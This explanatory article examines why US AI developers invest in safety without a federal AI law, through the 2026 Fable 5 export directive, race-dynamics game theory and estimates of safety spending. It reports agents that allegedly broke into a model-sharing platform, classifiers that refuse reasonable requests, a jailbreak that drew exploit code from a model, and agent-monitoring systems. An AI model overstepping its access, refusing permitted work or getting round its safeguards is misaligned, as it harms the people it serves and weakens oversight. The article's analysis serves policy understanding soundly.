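# Voluntary AI safety investment in the absence of US federal regulation

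## What binds US AI developers when Congress has passed no general AI law?

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) devotes to reducing harm from its systems. In the United States, most of it is voluntary. Congress has passed no general law on how much testing developers must do, which safeguards they must build or when they must hold a product back. Companies largely decide these things themselves, under pressure from state law, foreign law, lawsuits and occasional federal action under older statutes.

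### What safety investment consists of

Some safety investment is easy to picture, such as the salary of a researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities or the chips that run the tests, but much of it never appears as a line in a budget. The launch of Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, involved most forms of safety investment. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved people from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own teams spent "thousands of hours" red-teaming the safeguards, which means attacking them on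 purpose to find weak points.

As a safeguard on content, Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller automated systems that detect requests for help with hacking and block the answer. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, expecting this to catch more of the harmful ones. As a result, Fable 5 refuses reasonable requests, and users complained. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, a change it says "carries real costs for us with customers".

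A company can also limit or delay sales of a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A developer that holds back a model for a month loses that month's revenue from it, plus any advantage a rival gains in the meantime. These losses are hard for outsiders to measure, and Anthropic gave no dollar figures for them.

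The harms in question are frontier risks and harms to chatbot users. Frontier risks are severe, large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, such as automated cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of seven experts grade nine developers, reports, for example, that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them for as little as $50 a run. Harms to chatbot users, by contrast, happen to one person at a time in ordinary conversation. The Future of Life Institute also describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides.

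Money spent on one kind of harm may do nothing about the other. For example, a classifier that blocks attack code doesn't help a teenager in distress. The companies involved also overlap only in part. Legis1, a service that covers Congress, lists seven companies in an inquiry into chatbots and young users: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The *AI Safety Index* covers nine developers, including Anthropic but not Character Technologies or Snap. The evidence on chatbots is also limited. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a report for Congress, notes that much of it comes from short-term studies or the companies' own disclosures.

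### What federal law leaves out

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found in June 2025 that no federal law had established broad powers to regulate AI or prohibited any of it, and that recent Congresses had passed mainly narrower provisions. A year later, the law firm Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that there was still no such law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that consensus in Congress was still "elusive" in mid-September 2026.

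AI developers do not need a federal license to train or release a model. They also do not have to test a model before release, as drug makers must with a new medicine. No federal statute imposes a general duty of care on them, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Negligence law still covers AI companies, but it is mostly state law, and courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt.

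Presidents have tried to fill the gap with executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can cancel. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed the government to ensure the safety and security of AI systems and to protect Americans from their risks. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would also drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The law firm Proskauer describes this shift in policy as continuing with an AI Action Plan in July 2025, an order against state AI laws that December and a proposed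 legislative framework in March 2026.

The administration had a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models in the spring of 2026, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. On June 2 it issued Executive Order 14409, the text of which is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the scheme authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

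A developer with something to hide can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this weakness, and adds that the government may define covered models too narrowly or that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal policy under the 2023 order gave weight to AI safety, including whether systems act in line with human values, while the 2026 order is mainly about cybersecurity. The 2026 order does not address what chatbots say to lonely users.

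By the autumn, Trump's word for the approach was "self-police". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported his promise on September 29 that the government would not limit AI development. The accord the companies signed, which Duball covers in detail in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, had no announced means of enforcement.

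### What older statutes still allow

The federal government can still use powers it acquired for other purposes, including consumer protection. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the news site Forkast notes that it covers AI agents that deal with consumers. A developer that advertises a safeguard it does not run risks enforcement under the deception rule, even if no law required the safeguard. The rule is harder to apply to a developer that promised nothing, so it gives public safety promises some force but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making them. How much force depends on the Commission's willingness to enforce the rule. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission.

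The government can also influence AI developers through purchasing. A buyer as large as the Pentagon can reward safety work by writing it into contracts, but it penalized Anthropic for keeping limits on use, which safety advocates did not expect. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon also designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic went to court, and in April it told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and no view of its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026).

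### The Fable 5 directive

Export control turned out to be the strongest of these powers. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing scheme, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, effective immediately, to get a license before any export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Access by a foreign person anywhere in the world counted as an export, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

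The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 around its safeguards, and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code exploiting a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It added that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has the most to gain from both claims, but the first is specific enough for a rival to refute, and Sacks offered nothing as specific.

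The legal basis is easier to assess because Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two authorities Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a license where goods or technology might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, without public comment. The department had sent them fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

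Neither authority fits well. The regulation applies to a list of particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians and Danes. Using a model also may not count as an export, since the user receives only an answer and the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

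The department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can extract the technology this way, giving it access may amount to handing the technology over. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy from the same regulations. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing a compiled program an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

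Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took a more favorable view of the government's position in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He called the legal framework "facially plausible", partly because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technical information. But he wrote on June 15, a day before the letter became public, and the letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any class of answers. Given the published text, the Harvard Law Review's description, "novel and uncertain", seems more accurate. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

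The dispute ended by negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside federal testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation. No statute required any of this safety investment, but the promises were not entirely voluntary,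 because Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether it could sell its main product.

Mayer Brown describes a second company that previewed its new models to the government in the same weeks and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. The request was apparently enough to limit the release. The Future of Life Institute reports similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model.

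Even without a statute, the federal government can impose the most expensive safety measure, withdrawal from the market, in an evening. It is doubtful that this gives companies a reason to invest in safety beforehand, since Lutnick's letter set no standard that a developer could aim to meet. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models of comparable ability, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the *AI Safety Index*, a C+. It argued that the same test, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases, and it asked for a statutory process with clear technical grounds. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, but Rozenshtein, who has no model to sell, also concluded that Congress would have to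 write proper standards if the government means to switch models on and off.

### State law, European law and the courts

Most of the steadier legal pressure comes from states, the European Union and lawsuits. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). Other states have aimed at narrower targets such as chatbots, while some members of Congress have sought to preempt state rules altogether. Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with the European Union's AI Act. Developers can also be sued under existing law. Besides the wrongful-death cases, OpenAI faces a class action because its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors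 in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply when a chatbot causes harm.

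## Why would a company pay for safety that no law requires?

A company that builds AI systems can have commercial reasons to make them safe. Customers may avoid a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and businesses may refuse to connect their records to a system that leaks them. A bad accident harms a company's reputation and can bring lawsuits. Researchers with scarce skills can choose their employer, and some will not work for one they consider reckless. Many people in the industry also care how their products affect others, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while working at OpenAI. Finally, a company may act early to prevent or shape a law it expects. Economists call the prospect of such a law a regulatory threat.

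Customers give a company a reason to make its product safer if they can tell safe products from unsafe ones, because they will pay less for the unsafe ones. But few buyers can judge how safe a large AI model is, and Askell and colleagues add that even its developer may misjudge the risk. Buyers can wait for failures to come to light, which is tolerable for minor failures, such as a wrong answer about a refund, but much less so for catastrophic ones.

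For small failures, competition can raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Each agency pays for its own accidents, so one that prevents them lowers its costs and takes business from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency and it recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are often in the provider's position. The paper also leaves catastrophic risks out of its analysis.

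### Harm to outsiders

Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay to protect other people. A car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and an AI model that helps a hacker harms someone who may never have used it. Economists call such harm a negative externality. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing it because the people who benefit don't pay them.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but only up to what it can afford. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. On financial grounds alone, it would turn down a $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger completely.

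A sincere concern for safety could fill part of this gap. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case, one they do not find plausible. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them so. But a founder who sincerely wants to be careful still has to decide what to do when a less careful rival is about to release a better product.

### Racing to the precipice

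*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution always reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

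A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

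If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader cares only about its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Its expected payoff from staying behind is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader chose more safety than that, the runner-up would do better by overtaking, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

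With *μ* at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every row. More information raises it too, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns its rival is close. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the two-team risks from 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%. But adding teams can lower the risk. If *μ* is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats four others.

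A disaster in this model is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else. The model includes no harm to outsiders, and the teams neglect safety purely because they want to win. People in a laboratory seem to respond to similar pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain what they chose. They were volunteers playing a game, so a company's board may behave differently.

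### A game with two firms

The temptation to cut safety is easier to measure in a smaller game with invented numbers. Two firms compete for a prize of 100. If they choose the same level of safety, each has an even chance of winning, but a low-safety firm beats a high-safety one 70% of the time. High safety costs a firm 10, while low safety costs it 15 in expected accident losses. The table gives firm A's expected payoff first and firm B's second.

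| | B chooses high safety | B chooses low safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high safety** | 40, 40 | 20, 55 |
| **A chooses low safety** | 55, 20 | 35, 35 |

If B chooses high safety, A gets 55 from low safety and 40 from high safety. If B chooses low safety, A gets 35 and 20. Low safety is better for A by 15 in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms choose low safety and get 35 each, although each would get 40 if both chose high safety.

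In this example, safety costs 10 and saves 15, so a firm with no rival would invest in it. With a rival, low safety also raises a firm's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 when the prize is 100. Low safety gives up the net saving of 5, so the firm gains 15 by choosing it. Both firms would choose high safety if the expected penalty for low safety were above 15, or if high safety earned a reward of that size. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes one form of reward, a tax credit for safety research. But the gain from low safety grows with the prize. With a prize of 1,000 it would be 195, and a penalty that changed behavior when the prize was 100 would be a minor expense.

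### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues accept that AI development may have this structure, but they think companies can sometimes escape it. On their account, a company should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is its confidence that the rival will cooperate. The company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is therefore more likely when companies trust each other and gain a lot from mutual restraint. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival lets it down, gains little by cheating and suffers badly when everyone cheats.

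In the two-firm game, trust alone is not enough to make A choose high safety, so the payoffs have to change. A's expected payoff is 20 + 20*p* from high safety and 35 + 20*p* from low safety, so A prefers low safety even if it is certain that B will be careful.

Askell and colleagues give several reasons why real payoffs may be more favorable to safety. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats today can expect retaliation later. The advantage of being first may also be smaller than it looks, because a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. And drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They write that this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make failures expensive. AI developers in the United States face much less of that regulation, so the comparison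 is only weak evidence that they will avoid such a race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same conflict, with firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because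 firms spend some of them on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are more.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a selfish reason for restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may gain. A firm may also ask for regulation because a common rule relieves it of the pressure to match its rivals. Anthropic's request for a federal statute after the Fable 5 affair fits this explanation, but it fits a wish for predictable treatment equally well.

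Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about firms that act alone. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable would extend it to 69 months. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others move only partway toward it, and risk falls less than it would under the common rule.

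Gan's figures also suggest that extra time reduces the risk of catastrophe more than extra computing power for safety research does. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common rule. If every developer kept racing but raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance would still be 53.6%. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that five times as much computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. If the speedup were larger, the extra computing power would reduce the risk more.

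Researchers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe could slow companies down if no rule required it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it cannot. A catastrophe would hit all the players, so the risk appears in everyone's payoffs and cancels out when each player decides how soon to deploy.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different answer by modeling two firms that can see each other's progress and speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms pace themselves out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible. When both firms' capabilities are level with safety knowledge, pacing is at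 least as good for them as racing if the effective hazard, a measure of the danger that racing brings, is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). This is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing to the speed of safety progress, where *g* is that speed as a fraction of the firms' top speed and *α* − *β* is how fast profits grow when both firms advance together.

This result is encouraging only if companies believe that the danger is high and that it would hurt them soon enough to matter. It also depends on openness, because a firm that can hide its latest model until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues drew the opposite lesson about information, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to a rival that cheats. Real developers release new models every few months and have many chances to respond,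 so Fudenberg and Koh's setting seems closer to their situation.

### The threat of a law

A government can change the payoffs without passing a law if companies believe it might pass one. Suppose that in the two-firm game, a law follows with probability *p* if either firm or both choose low safety, and that the law reduces each firm's payoff by 40. If both are careful, there is no law. A firm that chooses low safety while its rival is careful now expects 55 − 40*p*, compared with 40 for staying careful. Once *p* exceeds 0.375, low safety has the lower expected payoff, so when both firms are careful, neither gains by switching.

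However, the threat of a law gives neither firm a reason to improve if both are already careless. If A alone improves, B's low safety can still trigger the law. A then expects 20 − 40*p* from high safety and 35 − 40*p* from low safety, so low safety is better for A by 15 however likely the law is. High safety at both firms and low safety at both firms are now both stable outcomes, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

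High safety is A's better choice only if *p*, multiplied by the chance that B will be careful, exceeds 0.375. If the law is as likely as not, A must be more than 75% sure that B will be careful. With more competitors, A has to trust all of them. If it has five rivals and each is 90% likely to be careful, there is only a 59% chance that all five will be.

Economists worked out much of this theory for pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, start with a regulator and a single firm. They show that some voluntary agreement always benefits both, and that the firm generally cuts more pollution under the agreement when legislation is more likely. With several firms, each may hope the others will do enough to prevent legislation.

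*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example of this free-riding. Two firms emit 10 units of pollution each, and the regulator threatens a tax unless the total falls to 16. If they share the cut, each earns 96. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with 64. But if one firm makes the whole cut, it earns 84 and the other earns 100. This last outcome is the equilibrium, and the regulator still gets the reduction it wanted. In AI safety, one firm is less able to make up for another's inaction, because making one developer's model safer does not make another's safer.

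*Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) models a situation closer to the two-firm game, in which a group of farmers pollutes the same water. Under one version of the threatened tax, meeting the target at the lowest possible cost and doing nothing are both equilibria for the farmers. In experiments with threats of this kind, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter and Segerson) found that the severity of the tax and the chance to communicate were critical to the outcome.

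Segerson and Wu also show why the threat of a tax is weaker when the tax would be delayed. If the tax arrives only after a period of failure, a farmer complies voluntarily only if the tax would cost sufficiently more than compliance. How much more depends on how heavily the farmer discounts the future. If the two cost the same, waiting is cheaper. By the same reasoning, an AI company that expects a law in three years, requiring only what it could do today, saves three years of expense by waiting.

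The design of the threatened law also matters. So far the law has cost the careful firm as much as the careless one. If it instead costs nothing to a firm that already meets its standard, then against a careless B, A gets 20 from high safety and 35 − 40*p* from low safety. As long as *p* exceeds 0.375, high safety is A's better choice whatever B does, so the two firms no longer both end up careless.

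*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models the threat of regulation as coming from consumers. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to pay to organize and lobby for a stricter rule. If organizing is too expensive, firms face no threat and make no voluntary cuts. If it is very cheap, firms may also make none, because the cuts needed to keep consumers from lobbying would be too large. Firms make voluntary cuts that prevent a law when the cost of organizing is between these extremes.

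Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that no regulation covered at the time. US emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more members of conservation groups per person had lower releases, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join such groups. They take membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. But a state with many conservationists probably also has customers and employees who dislike pollution, so some of the effect may come from other private motives. A 1987 federal rule also required companies to disclose their releases, so the law contributed to these voluntary reductions.

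Companies may be able to prevent a law by adopting weaker safety measures than it would have required. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials were given descriptions of voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs reduced all three groups' support for much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Maxwell and colleagues are more positive, since in their main case successful self-regulation leaves both firms and consumers better off than a lobbying battle would have. But they also find that it can leave pollution further from the social ideal.

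Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House accord of September 2026, which gives it roughly the form that worked best in those experiments. Whatever the companies intended, a joint promise like this could weaken demand for a statute. It is hard to judge how strong the remaining threat of regulation is. President Trump's promise not to limit AI development makes a federal law less likely, but state legislatures could still pass their own laws. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, companies would have less reason to act early.

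### Does safety slow a company down?

All these games simplify real competition. A company may not know that its safety work is inadequate, so it can defect without meaning to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. Many models also assume that the race ends, whereas AI developers may keep competing, with the lead changing hands.

The result depends most on the assumption that safety slows a firm down. In the two-firm game, the careless firm beats the careful one 70% of the time. If that figure were below 55%, the dilemma would disappear, and both firms would pay for safety without any penalty or threat. At 54%, for example, a firm facing a careful rival would get 40 from high safety and 39 from low safety, and a firm facing a careless rival would get 36 from high safety and 35 from low safety.

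Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has pushed companies toward safer models. The pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. This is plausible for ordinary products, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Tsoy similarly assumes that a developer can add safety training without making its model less useful.

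Other safety measures, such as the filters on Fable 5 or a delayed release, clearly do make it harder for a company to compete. So the race models fit some kinds of safety investment much better than others. Companies have good reasons to pay for work that makes a product more dependable. They have weaker reasons to pay for filters against misuse, which mostly protect outsiders, or to hold a model back, which reduces risk the most in Gan's calculations.

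Developers in a race may give safety work lower priority even when it helps their products. Askell and colleagues note that their argument holds even if safety work speeds up development, as long as the same money or computing power would speed it up more elsewhere. A developer may therefore value its alignment team, profit from what the team produces and still give the next batch of chips to the people training a bigger model.

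## How much do developers spend on safety?

No frontier developer appears to have published a full account of its safety spending. The closest so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of internal figures released on September 17, 2026. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power from July 13 to July 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

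Anthropic's 6% figure excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. It also excludes the computing power that runs the company's safety classifiers, including the filters on Fable 5. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates conservative. Safety had a larger share, about 12%, of the research that AI systems themselves carry out. Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of the effort can be larger than its share of computing power.

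Anthropic measured safety's share itself, and over only one week. A large training run that week would have made the share lower than usual, and a quiet week would have made it higher. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to let independent evaluators monitor them.

The same release covers Anthropic's supervision of its own AI agents. One system checks actions before the agents take them, and it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to human reviewers. All of this is safety investment, but the figures don't show how much Anthropic spent on chips or wages.

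### Counting people and papers

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimates how many people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her total as about 373, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

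Mentat objects that the count never defines safety work. The total of 11,000 also covers everyone at the companies, including people who do no research, so safety's share of research staff must be higher than 3.4%. A count of full-time safety staff misses an engineer who spends two days a week testing a model for dangerous abilities, and it would have missed the people Anthropic moved onto cyber safeguards for a month before the Fable 5 launch.

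Headcounts go out of date quickly too. Fortune (2026) reported that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, a safety team has to reach about two and a half times its size within a year to keep the same share of staff.

Published research is easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a Google language model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. According to a statistical model of the results, the safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

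This result is weaker than it looks. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the count left out. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share. All three companies keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret, so the published total omits much of the work that competes with safety research for staff and chips. A short post also counts as much as a year-long project. Anthropic's safety share may have fallen only because the company now has more products to write about.

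### What company accounts show

Converting a share of spending into dollars requires a total. The research group Epoch AI broke down Anthropic's 2025 spending using press reports of projections the company made that December. Projected expenses were about $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion was for training models, which Epoch AI treats as research and development computing, and $2.7 billion was for running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and all other expenses.

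Applying Anthropic's 6% to the $4.1 billion gives about $250 million a year. This figure only indicates the rough scale, because the 6% comes from one week in 2026 and the $4.1 billion is a projection for 2025. It also leaves out salaries, classifiers and the revenue Anthropic gave up by holding models back.

Epoch AI also covers two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Research computing took about 45% of MiniMax's expenses and 59% of Z.ai's, compared with 42% at Anthropic. None of the three breakdowns lists safety spending separately, so going public does not necessarily lead a developer to disclose it.

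Safety spending is hard to measure partly because of how companies buy chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic filing that describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company that works this way doesn't buy chips specifically for safety, so estimating its safety spending requires deciding which jobs on the shared machines were safety work.

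### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's work would add to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

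OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power, 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, but was vague about when the safety team would receive it. A source told Fortune that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*).

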